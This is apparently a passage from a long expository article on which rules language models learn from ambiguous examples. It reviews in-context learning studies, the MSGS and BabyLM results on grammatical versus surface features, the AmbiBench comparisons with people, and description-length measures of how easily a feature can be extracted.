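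Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size can't learn new meanings for label words from a prompt seems too strong. The prompts still included the ordinary instruction to classify reviews as positive or negative, which contradicted the examples, and none included more than eight examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn swapped labels from examples on some tasks. Neutral labels avoid the conflict between instruction and examples. Reversing which symbol means "yes" in half of the prompts also helps control for any bias the model has toward one symbol.

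### Testing on new texts

The basic check is to have the model label texts it hasn't seen. The experimenter should first remove near copies of the training texts from the test set. If "My brother sold the car" is a training example and "My brother sold the van" is a test item, a model can get the second right by remembering the first.

Holding back some of the pronouns from training makes the test stricter. For example, the only first-person pronouns in the training texts might be "I", "my" and "we", and those in the test texts "me", "mine" and "us". A model that does well has probably learned something about first-person pronouns as a class. Failure is harder to interpret, because the narrower rule "contains 'I', 'my' or 'we'" also fits every training example.

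Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model labels 18 of 20 new texts correctly, the usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 103%, which has an impossible upper limit. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends other standard intervals, some of them Bayesian. An exact binomial interval runs from 68% to 99% for 18 out of 20, from 83% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 98% to 100% for 200 out of 200. These intervals also assume that the items are independent, but 200 sentences made from one template are not independent.

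Even with a narrow interval, we can't tell from the score alone which rule the model followed. Suppose that four out of five first-person texts contain "I". A model that looks only for "I" will label all the "no" texts correctly and 80% of the "yes" texts, for a total of 90%. An experimenter who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that the model had nearly learned the pronoun rule. All of its errors would be on texts with "my" or "us" but no "I", so it is important to report accuracy separately for each pronoun and for each kind of "no" text.

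A more direct approach is to alter a text and see whether the model's answer changes, as Sherburn and colleagues did with some of the inputs in their ArticulateRules dataset. Replacing "I sold the car" with "Anna sold the car" should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Adding an exclamation mark, changing the topic or making the tone more formal should not change the answer as long as the pronoun "I" stays.

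Correlations in ordinary test texts can't replace testing with edits. Eisenstein shows, with a small artificial grammar, that a feature can correlate with the label even though changing it would never change the label. Exclamation marks might be like this for the pronoun rule. He also shows the reverse, where changing a feature would change the label but the two don't correlate. For example, under the rule "contains 'the' or 'a', but not both", adding "the" to a text without it always changes the label. But if half of all texts contain "a", regardless of whether they contain "the", then texts with "the" get the label "yes" exactly as often as texts without it, so "the" would look irrelevant in a table of correlations.

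### How models do with more examples and unfamiliar tests

The counting argument gives the number of examples that would be enough for a perfect reasoner choosing from a limited list of rules, but models often need more. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE on nine tasks with up to 100 examples in the prompt, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. Average accuracies were highest with 50 to 100 examples.

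The tasks used artificial strings, mazes and graphs, to keep the models from relying on what they knew about language. One task, deciding whether a string of a's, b's and c's contained "abcabb", was effectively a toy rule. With the best kind of prompt, the four models averaged 94% on it, which is about as high as a perfect learner would score, since de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items. They averaged 80% on deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s had an even number of zeros, and 61% on checking whether one half of a string was the reverse of the other. Scores on tasks that looked similar could differ by as much as 31 percentage points. On half of the tasks, simple older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar examples, did better than the models' average.

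With many examples, models given random words as instructions were about as accurate as models given proper instructions. But accuracy fell when de Wynter generated the test items with different statistics from the examples, and it fell most when the prompt asked the model to work through the problem in steps. The study left out models trained to reason at length before answering, and its four models are well behind those of late 2026, so its exact scores are out of date. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar items still suggests testing the pronoun rule on texts unlike the examples. If the examples are all short sentences about family life, some of the test texts should be business letters or sports reports.

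### Rules, stored examples and averages

A model can label new texts correctly in several ways. It may apply a rule that uses only the pronoun, or it may compare the whole text with the examples and copy the label of the most similar ones. Psychologists call the second kind of learning exemplar-based. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) introduced a test that separates the two, which works like this for the pronoun rule:

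| Text | Pronoun | Tense | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog sleeps. | no | present | no |
| The dog slept. | no | past | no |
| My dog sleeps. | yes | present | yes |
| My dog slept. | yes | past | (held back for the test) |

A learner that has learned the pronoun rule will answer "yes" to "My dog slept", but one that compares whole texts will be undecided, because that text is equally similar to "The dog slept" and "My dog sleeps", which have opposite labels.

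Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They used small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained from scratch on artificial data. When the networks learned the labels through training, which stored the information in their weights, they always followed the rule. When the examples were only in the input, the networks split evenly between the two labels, as a learner that compares examples would. On this evidence, fine-tuning and prompting could lead a model to different rules even with the same examples.

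Pretrained language models fit this pattern less closely. Chan and colleagues gave them prompts with colour and shape words as the two features and nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion followed it less, and one with 1 billion hardly followed it at all. They suspect that training on language gives large models a tendency to follow rules. In support of this, they found that a small network also followed rules from examples in its input after training on data that required it to. The comparison covers only three sizes of one family of models from 2022, so it would be risky to extend the trend to current models without testing them.

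Training a language model on examples doesn't guarantee that it will follow a rule either. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and fine-tuned models a made-up verb, "blorked", using only active sentences, then tested them on passive ones. In the first experiment, white things always blorked red things, a pattern that no known English verb follows. People placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones. The language models, which had at most 2.8 billion parameters, did worse on the passives. Some of them succeeded when the sentences described people blorking drinks, which made the verb resemble "drink" or "sip".

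The comparison slightly favours people, because Wilson and Frank excluded 16 of the 56 participants in the first experiment, most of them for failing to learn the active pattern. Still, the result suggests that a small model fine-tuned on a toy rule may extend it to new texts only when the words behave like words it already knows, so test items that use the usual vocabulary could overstate what the model has learned.

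A learner could also average the examples for each label into a prototype and give a new text the label of the closest prototype, which is a middle way between following a rule and remembering every example. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of eight models (1 to 27 billion parameters) with the predictions of six simple learning methods. The prototype method predicted the models' answers best, ahead of methods that stored every example. The models weren't making the best use of their internal information, since some of the other methods would have classified the texts more accurately from it.

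A prototype learner would do well on the pronoun rule if first-person texts were already close together in the model's internal representation. Other features the "yes" examples shared, such as a personal tone, could cause errors because the average would include them too.

### Matching a rule without using it

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with people on 112 rules about coloured shapes, such as "blue or small" or "same colour as another object in the set". For each rule, the learner labelled about 75 objects in small sets and saw the correct answers after each set. Loo and colleagues took the human results from an earlier experiment and described the same objects to the models in words, such as "medium blue rectangle".

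On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time and people 93.2% for the 34 rules about an object's own features. For the 78 rules that also involved other objects in the set, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people 79.2%. Gemma-7B, a much smaller model, did about as well as people over all 112 rules (84.0% against 83.5%).

Loo and colleagues caution that this accuracy doesn't establish that the models learned the rules, and a second experiment supports this. They asked GPT-4 to write down the rule before labelling each new set. For the simpler rules, its labels were still correct 93.4% of the time in the last quarter, but its final written rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of them. For example, when the true rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 wrote "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels it had seen. Its answers agreed with its own written rules 96.3%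 of the time, so it seems to have been following these approximate rules, though writing them first may have contributed to that agreement. Even so, a model with human-level accuracy was often using a rule that the experimenter hadn't intended.

Even perfect agreement with the rule wouldn't show that the model follows it, because different processes can produce the same answers. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, an open model with public training data, turns made-up adjectives into nouns. English adds "-ity" to some adjectives ("available", "availability") and "-ness" to others ("selfish", "selfishness"). The researchers built one computer model that applied rules and another that compared each word with stored examples, then checked which better predicted GPT-J's choices.

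For the regular endings, "-able" and "-ish", the similarity and rule models matched GPT-J equally well, so its behaviour didn't show how it worked. They differed only for endings where English varies. For adjectives in "-ous", the best similarity model matched GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the best rule model 65.7%. For "-ive" the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, which is not a statistically significant difference. This is modest evidence that GPT-J works by similarity. The regular endings matter more here because a toy rule is completely regular by design. A model that follows such a rule perfectly could be applying the rule or comparing examples, and we can't tell which from its answers to ordinary test texts.

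To find out, researchers can look inside the model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use up to 12 examples in a prompt to label sentences by topic, sentiment or language. They ran a model on two almost identical prompts, copied internal activations from one run into the other, and measured how the answer changed. They found that the model stores with each label in the prompt the class of the sentence before it, such as "pleasant" or "unpleasant". It then works out the new sentence's class and retrieves the labels stored with a matching class.

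This record contains the sentence's class but apparently little else about the sentence that affects the answer. In one set of prompts, when Gao and Gao replaced an example's sentence with one of the opposite class but kept the label, the odds of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%. If the model compared the new text with each stored sentence, the same-class replacement should have had a larger effect.

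These models already had categories for topic, sentiment and language. A less familiar rule might not work the same way, because Xiong and colleagues found that examples teach a model much less when the labels depend on a feature that it represents only weakly. An experimenter could run Gao and Gao's replacement test on the pronoun rule by replacing "I loved that holiday" with "Please send us the invoice", which keeps a first-person pronoun but removes the personal tone. If the model had recorded the presence of a pronoun, its answers should hardly change. A large change would suggest that it had recorded the tone.

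## Setting two rules against each other

Every sentence falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains "the" and whether it has a past-tense verb. To find out which of these two rules a model prefers, an experimenter can train it on two of the groups and test it on the other two:

| | Past-tense verb | No past-tense verb |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "the" | The dog slept. (training, label 1) | The dog sleeps. (test) |
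| Doesn't contain "the" | A dog slept. (test) | A dog sleeps. (training, label 0) |

In this example of a crossed design, "the" and the past tense always appear together in the training sentences, so both rules fit every label. In the test sentences, the word and the tense never appear together. A model that learned the past-tense rule will label "A dog slept" 1 and "The dog sleeps" 0, while a model that learned the rule about "the" will do the reverse.

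Linguists call a crossed design a "poverty of the stimulus" design, after an argument about how children learn grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) explain in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children consistently arrive at the same complex rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children must have inborn constraints on the grammars they consider. A crossed design puts a language model in a similar position on a smaller scale, because the labelled examples it learns from fit more than one rule.

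The experimenter needs both test groups because a model may have learned a combination of the two rules. "Contains 'the' and has a past-tense verb" and "contains 'the' or has a past-tense verb" both fit the training labels, but the first gives 0 to both kinds of test sentence and the second gives 1. If the test had only sentences like "A dog slept", which has a past-tense verb but no "the", a model using the first combination would appear to follow the "the" rule, and a model using the second would appear to follow the tense rule.

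Some pairs of rules can't fill all four groups. Every text that satisfies "contains the pronoun 'I'" also satisfies "contains a first-person pronoun", so a test of these near-duplicates has to rely on sentences that satisfy only the second rule, such as "My brother sold the car".

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of test answers that match a given rule. Si and colleagues call this h-accuracy, where h stands for the rule:

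h-accuracy = (test texts on which the model's answer matches rule h) ÷ (all test texts)

Because the two rules disagree on every test text, their two accuracies always add up to 100%.

Warstadt and colleagues use a correlation instead, which they call the linguistic bias score. It runs from 1, when the model always follows the grammatical rule, to −1, when it always follows the surface rule. To calculate it, they treat the grammatical rule's labels as correct and count the right 1s (TP), right 0s (TN), wrong 1s (FP) and wrong 0s (FN):

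score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose a test has five sentences like "A dog slept" and five like "The dog sleeps", and the model answers 1 to four of the first kind and one of the second. Its answers match the past-tense rule on eight of the ten sentences, so its accuracy is 80% for that rule and 20% for the "the" rule. Under the past-tense rule, the model gives four correct 1s, four correct 0s, one wrong 1 and one wrong 0, so the score is (16 − 1) ÷ √625 = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. The score equals twice the accuracy minus 1 when, as here, the two test groups are the same size and the errors are split evenly between them.

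A score near zero can mean that the model guessed or that it followed each rule half the time. A score averaged over several training runs can also be zero because half the runs ended at 1 and half at −1.

### Grammar against surface features

Warstadt and colleagues built the largest experiment of this kind for fine-tuning, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS (pronounced "messages"). It uses nine features, which they illustrate with these sentences:

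| Feature | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *Surface features* | | |
| Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Starts with "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |
| Is longer than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Has "the" before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
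| *Grammatical features* | | |
| Has an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Contains an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Uses the control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Has a main verb ending in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |

The control construction is the least familiar of these. An example is "Sue is eager to sleep", where "eager" describes Sue. "Sue is likely to sleep" is a different construction, because "likely" describes the chance that she will sleep.

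Pairing each of the four grammatical features with each of the five surface features gives 20 ambiguous tasks. Each of the nine features also has a control task, in which it alone predicts the label. The controls are needed because a model that can't detect adjectives will rely on "the", whichever feature it would otherwise favour. Warstadt and colleagues left out any result where the same model, fine-tuned with the same settings, had scored below 0.7 on the control for either feature. They had already dropped a tenth feature, whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites such as "little" and "big", because only one of their models could learn it.

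The real sentences are more complicated than the illustrations. These come from the task that sets "main verb ends in '-ing'" against "contains 'the'":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
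| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

Every sentence here has an "-ing" verb somewhere, so a model has to work out which verb is the main one. The test sentences come from different templates from the training sentences, so the model can't succeed by remembering a sentence pattern. For features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test uses different words too.

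A model might fail on the new templates for reasons unrelated to its preference between the two rules. To check for this, MSGS includes other sentences from these templates on which the rules agree. A model that has learned either rule should label these correctly.

### Detecting a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues tested how a model's preferences depend on the amount of text it was pretrained on. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia articles and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the publicly available RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each of the thirteen models 267 times, covering every task, several settings and different numbers of counterexamples.

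Most models did almost perfectly on most of the controls, even those pretrained on only 1 million words. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, which models learned poorly if they were pretrained on fewer than 100 million words.

All twelve models pretrained on less data favoured surface features overall, including the three that had read 1 billion words. Only RoBERTa-base consistently tended towards grammatical features, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. In this experiment, models therefore needed much more pretraining to prefer grammatical features than to detect them. A model could detect a grammatical feature after 100 million words or fewer, but still prefer a surface feature after ten times as much text.

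It is harder to say how much text a model needs before its preference changes. Warstadt and colleagues put the change somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, but they tested no models in between and only one at 30 billion. That model, RoBERTa-base, was also trained on news and web pages that were not in the others' training data, so the kind of text may have mattered as well as the amount.

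### How many counterexamples change the outcome

Real training data usually contains a few examples that contradict a shortcut. To imitate this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counterexamples, where the two rules disagree and the label follows the grammatical one.

| Words read in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule overtook the surface rule |
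|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Results were already mixed with none |

One counterexample is enough to disprove the surface rule, but fine-tuning adjusts the model gradually to reduce its errors, and a surface rule with ten counterexamples still gets 99.9% of the labels right. The number of counterexamples needed before a model stops following the surface rule therefore measures the strength of its preference for that rule. This number can distinguish two models that would both score −1 without any counterexamples.

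A model can give up one rule without adopting the other. When a rule about irregular verbs competed with one about title case, models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following the title-case rule but never adopted the verb rule. Models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words adopted the verb rule reliably only with 100 counterexamples, whereas RoBERTa-base needed ten.

### The preference depends on the pair

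The results varied greatly between pairs of features, so "models prefer surface features" is too broad a conclusion. Most of the models favoured the grammatical feature over sentence length, even without counterexamples. They strongly favoured title case over grammar, and less strongly favoured "the" and word order over grammar. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually favoured grammar over the presence of "the" without counterexamples.

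Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, later ran MSGS on other models and found a similar pattern. Their paper is about the effect of letting a model look up related text during pretraining, but it also gives results for two models that had no such help. One was BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa that had read about 3 billion words, and the other was a model of their own that had read about 400 million. The scores below are averages over the four grammatical features:

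| Surface feature | BERT | Samuel and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Contains "the" | 0.28 | −0.63 |
| Has "the" before "a" | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Starts with "the" | −0.55 | −0.95 |
| Is in title case | −0.95 | −1.00 |

The range within each column is much wider than the difference between the models' overall averages, which were −0.10 and −0.47. An experimenter would conclude that both models prefer grammar after testing only sentence length, but the opposite after testing only title case. This may be partly because some features are easier to detect than others. Samuel and colleagues report that length was generally the hardest surface feature for their models, while title case changes the tokens of most words in a sentence.

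Repeated runs of the same model also gave very different scores. Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned each model 20 times per pair and attributed a change in one average, from −0.47 to −0.40, to this variation. Small differences in MSGS scores from one or two runs are therefore unreliable.

### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

The best-known later use of MSGS was in BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child hears. In the 2023 round, entrants could use at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track. The organisers kept MSGS secret until two weeks before the deadline so that nobody could tune a model to it. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) describes the reduced version they used, which has three grammatical and two surface features, giving six ambiguous tasks and five controls.

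*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for each ambiguous task. ELC-BERT and Contextualizer were winning entries. For comparison, the organisers also ran RoBERTa-base and Meta's Llama 2 70B, which were trained on far more text than the entries, about 2 trillion tokens in Llama's case.

| Grammatical feature against surface feature | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
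|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction against "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction against "the" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in "-ing" against "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb in "-ing" against "the" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective against "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Adjective against "the" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
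| Average | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Llama 2 and ELC-BERT have opposite preferences on five of the six tasks. Llama 2 almost always chose the control construction over "the", but almost never chose the form of the main verb over word order. Neither model has a general preference for grammar or for surface features, so the averages leave out most of the test's findings.

These results also weaken the claim that training on more text leads models to prefer grammar. Llama 2 was trained on thousands of times more text than the RoBERTa models trained on 1 billion words, yet it still relied on surface features on average. ELC-BERT did better after training on 100 million words, although it went through them more than 450 times. The 2020 study found its trend within one family of models, trained and tested in one way, and the trend may not hold across different designs.

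The two results for RoBERTa-base are hard to reconcile. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues highlighted its tendency to classify sentences by the form of a particular verb when the presence of "the" predicted the labels just as well. The same model scored −0.95 on that pair of rules in BabyLM. The BabyLM organisers used their own fine-tuning script and removed sentences containing words that were rare in the competition's training text. Either change could explain the difference, as could ordinary variation between runs.

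Readers of the BabyLM results should also check which MSGS average they are looking at. Llama 2 scores 0.26 on MSGS in the main results table, but its average on the ambiguous tasks is −0.24. The higher number seems to include the five controls, where a good score shows only that the model can detect the feature. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), a paper on another of the entries, plots the controls and the ambiguous tasks separately, which avoids this confusion. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues describe the scores on the ambiguous tasks as largely negative. Bazin and colleagues' survey of this research lists MSGS as a benchmark for the first BabyLM round but not for the second or third.

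### Sentiment against surface features in a prompt

Si and colleagues applied the crossed design to in-context learning. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well, and no instruction. They tested the model on 1,200 texts that get different labels under the two rules, and averaged the results over three random choices of examples. They shuffled the examples and corrected for any general tendency of the model to favour one label.

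They used two versions of GPT-3. Davinci was the original model, trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002 had further training to follow instructions. With film and restaurant reviews, they set sentiment against five kinds of simpler rule. The table gives the share of answers that followed sentiment:

| Rule competing with sentiment | Davinci | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with an exclamation mark or a full stop | 98.3% | 99.1% |
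| Is shorter or longer than about 40 words | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Contains "food", or contains "nice" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Contains a word in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Is about a film or a restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |

Both models almost ignored the surface features. Davinci had little preference between sentiment and topic, which is also a matter of meaning.

Results on the other tasks were too mixed to conclude from this that prompted models go by meaning and fine-tuned ones by form. When the usual task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, davinci went by that relationship in only 32% of its answers and by simpler features, such as shared words or the source of the text, in the rest. Text-davinci-002 went by the relationship in 66%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, davinci followed the correct answer 38% of the time and text-davinci-002 73%. Si and colleagues suggest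 that text-davinci-002 had seen similar tasks in its instruction training. Neither model showed much preference between a comment's toxicity and features such as the religion or gender it mentioned.

### Steering the model towards the other rule

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models follow a rule of the experimenter's choice, using four methods separately. For a rule about length, they worked like this:

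- Label words: the labels become "short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0.
- Instruction: the prompt begins by asking whether the review is longer than 40 words.
- Explanations: each example includes a sentence such as "The review is shorter than 40 words" before its label.
- Disambiguating examples: eight of the 16 examples are replaced by texts on which sentiment and length disagree, labelled by length.

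The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the competing rule instead of sentiment, calculated as 100% minus the share that followed sentiment:

| Intended rule | No help | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Word in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
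| "Food" or "nice" | 2.2% | 12.4% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 34.3% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | 14.6% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Three of the methods switched the model almost completely from sentiment to topic. When the same methods were used for the surface features, the model often still followed sentiment. The most striking case was punctuation with disambiguating examples, where the model followed sentiment on 98% of the test texts even though sentiment gave the wrong label for eight of the 16 examples and punctuation gave the right one for all of them. In MSGS, by contrast, counterexamples making up 1% of the training set were enough to change the outcome for most models.

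Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning differs from ordinary training. A prompted model may partly be recognising a task it already knows, such as sorting reviews by sentiment, instead of learning from the examples how texts relate to labels.

The model may also have been unable to detect some of these features. Si and colleagues report no controls like those in MSGS, so their results can't fully separate a preference for sentiment from trouble with punctuation. The H-Test gives some reason to suspect trouble with punctuation, since text-only models of the same period performed at chance on final punctuation. Even when explicitly told to go by the final punctuation mark, text-davinci-002 did so only 15% of the time. The topic result doesn't have this problem, because the model followed topic almost perfectly once it had help.

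Across all tasks, text-davinci-002 followed the less usual rule in 30.5% of its answers without help. Label words and instructions each raised this by about 24 percentage points, explanations by 34 and disambiguating examples by 21. For davinci, which started at 46.9%, instructions lowered the rate by 2 points, while the other three methods raised it by 14 to 19. Davinci had no instruction training, and it apparently learned more from examples of the rule than from a statement of it.

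These percentages are out of date, because Si and colleagues ran both models in January 2023 and current models follow instructions far better. Their method still works for any model that accepts a prompt, so an experimenter can measure a newer model's preferences instead of assuming that they match GPT-3's.

### People on the same kind of task

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) compared models with people on their test, AmbiBench, which has six features in three pairs. One pair is the subject (a person or an animal) and the place (indoors or outdoors), so the label for "The researcher is in the museum" could depend on either one. The score is the share of answers that match the feature the experimenters chose.

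In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences that fitted both features, along with an instruction. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 did almost as well, and the other models did much worse.

The second experiment gave up to 20 examples and did not name the feature. This time text-davinci-002 did better than people, though Tamkin and colleagues caution that participants may have been tired or distracted. Every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples are enough to identify the feature and then makes no mistakes.

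Models can learn to make better use of such examples. After Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, it caught up with text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without ambiguity didn't help. The model had apparently learned a general way to identify which feature the labels depended on, since neither of the test features had appeared in its fine-tuning data. All these models are as old as those in the study by Si and colleagues.

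### When a preference counts as a mistake

The sign of an MSGS score depends on the choice to label the test sentences by the grammatical rule. If Warstadt and colleagues had labelled them by the surface rule, every score would have changed sign with the same models. MSGS made up 20% of the overall score in BabyLM, so an entry lost points for relying on the word "the". Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues argue that a model that tends to use abstract features should handle unfamiliar sentences better. That is sensible for most tasks people set, but nothing in an ambiguous training set makes the grammatical rule the correct one.

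Suppose a forum moderator wants a language model to find posts that contain words in capitals. As examples, she gives it eight angry posts with such words and eight friendly posts without them. Judging by its behaviour on reviews, text-davinci-002 would probably have flagged angry posts instead, and she would have called that a failure. A second moderator who wanted to find angry posts could have chosen the same 16 examples and been happy with the same answers.

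The same preference for one rule over another can count as high or low accuracy, depending on which rule the experimenter wanted the model to learn. On a balanced test with evenly split errors, a model that scores −0.9 when tense competes with "the" is 95% accurate if the experimenter wanted the rule about "the", but 5% accurate if they wanted the rule about tense.

People also favour some features over others. One pair in AmbiBench sets negation ("may not be in the film studio") against whether the sentence names someone. When negation was the intended feature, people scored 100%, even though the instruction did not name the feature and the two examples fitted both. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable. The same preference would have led them to wrong answers whenever the name was the intended feature and the two features pointed to different labels.

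## Predicting which rule a model will learn

In the MSGS experiments, the same model could favour grammar over sentence length but title case over grammar. Knowing that a rule is grammatical is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn it. An experimenter could test every pair of rules directly, but nine features make 36 pairs and 37 features make 666. Measuring each feature once and using those measurements to predict which feature in any pair the model will favour would be much less work.

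### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzling error by BERT. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence implies the other, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both sentences contain the same words. Yet 10% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap had a different label. BERT's activations also contained information that could have prevented the error, since other researchers had trained classifiers on them that could tell who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy.

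Their explanation is that a model may represent a feature in a form that is hard to use. They call the ease of picking up a feature its extractability and measure it by description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had applied to language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Description length is the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the texts:

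1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at one bit each.
2. Sender and receiver train identical classifiers on the labels sent so far.
3. The classifier predicts the next block. Each label in that block costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.
4. They repeat this with larger and larger blocks and add up the bits.

A label costs 1 bit when the classifier is guessing, and 0.0145 bits when it gives the correct label a probability of 99%. Suppose a classifier needs 100 labels to learn "contains 'the'" and 400 to learn "has a past-tense verb". It guesses until then and gives every later label 99%. For 1,000 labels, the description lengths are:

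- Contains "the": 100 + 900 × 0.0145 ≈ 113 bits
- Has a past-tense verb: 400 + 600 × 0.0145 ≈ 409 bits

The classifier ends up equally accurate on both rules, so comparing final accuracy would not show the difference. Lovering and colleagues calculate relative extractability by dividing the description length of the shortcut by that of the intended feature. If "the" is the shortcut and tense is the intended feature, the result is 113 ÷ 409, or about 0.28. A value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

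Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights change during this measurement. Unlike a linear probe on fixed activations, their extractability therefore measures how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature on its own, which is close to what they wanted to predict.

They expected the outcome to depend on extractability and evidence. Evidence is the share of training examples that are counterexamples to the shortcut, meaning they have the shortcut without the intended feature.

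The first test used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers, with "contains the number 2" as the shortcut. When the intended rule was "contains the number 1", the two rules were about equally extractable, and the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training set. When the intended rule was "the first number equals the last", the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training set. The description length was about 290 bits for the first intended rule and 398,000 bits for the second. Sending the 200,000 labels without a classifier would have taken only 200,000 bits, so the classifiers trained on the early blocks did worse than guessing on the second rule.

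Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on 20 pairs of features in English sentences made from templates. The intended feature was always whether a sentence followed a certain rule of grammar, such as the one for "ever". The shortcut paired with this rule was the presence of a negative word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" both contain a negative word, but only the first is grammatical.

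For each pair of intended feature and shortcut, the researchers raised the share of counterexamples in steps from 0% to 50% and noted where the model became almost perfect. The less extractable the intended feature was, the more counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. BERT and T5 learned every intended feature when no shortcut competed with it, so they didn't fail because they were unable to detect the feature. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, they often learned it without any counterexamples.

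Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that extractability causes the preference. They suggest testing this by first training a model on a related task that makes one feature easier to extract, then checking whether its preference changes.

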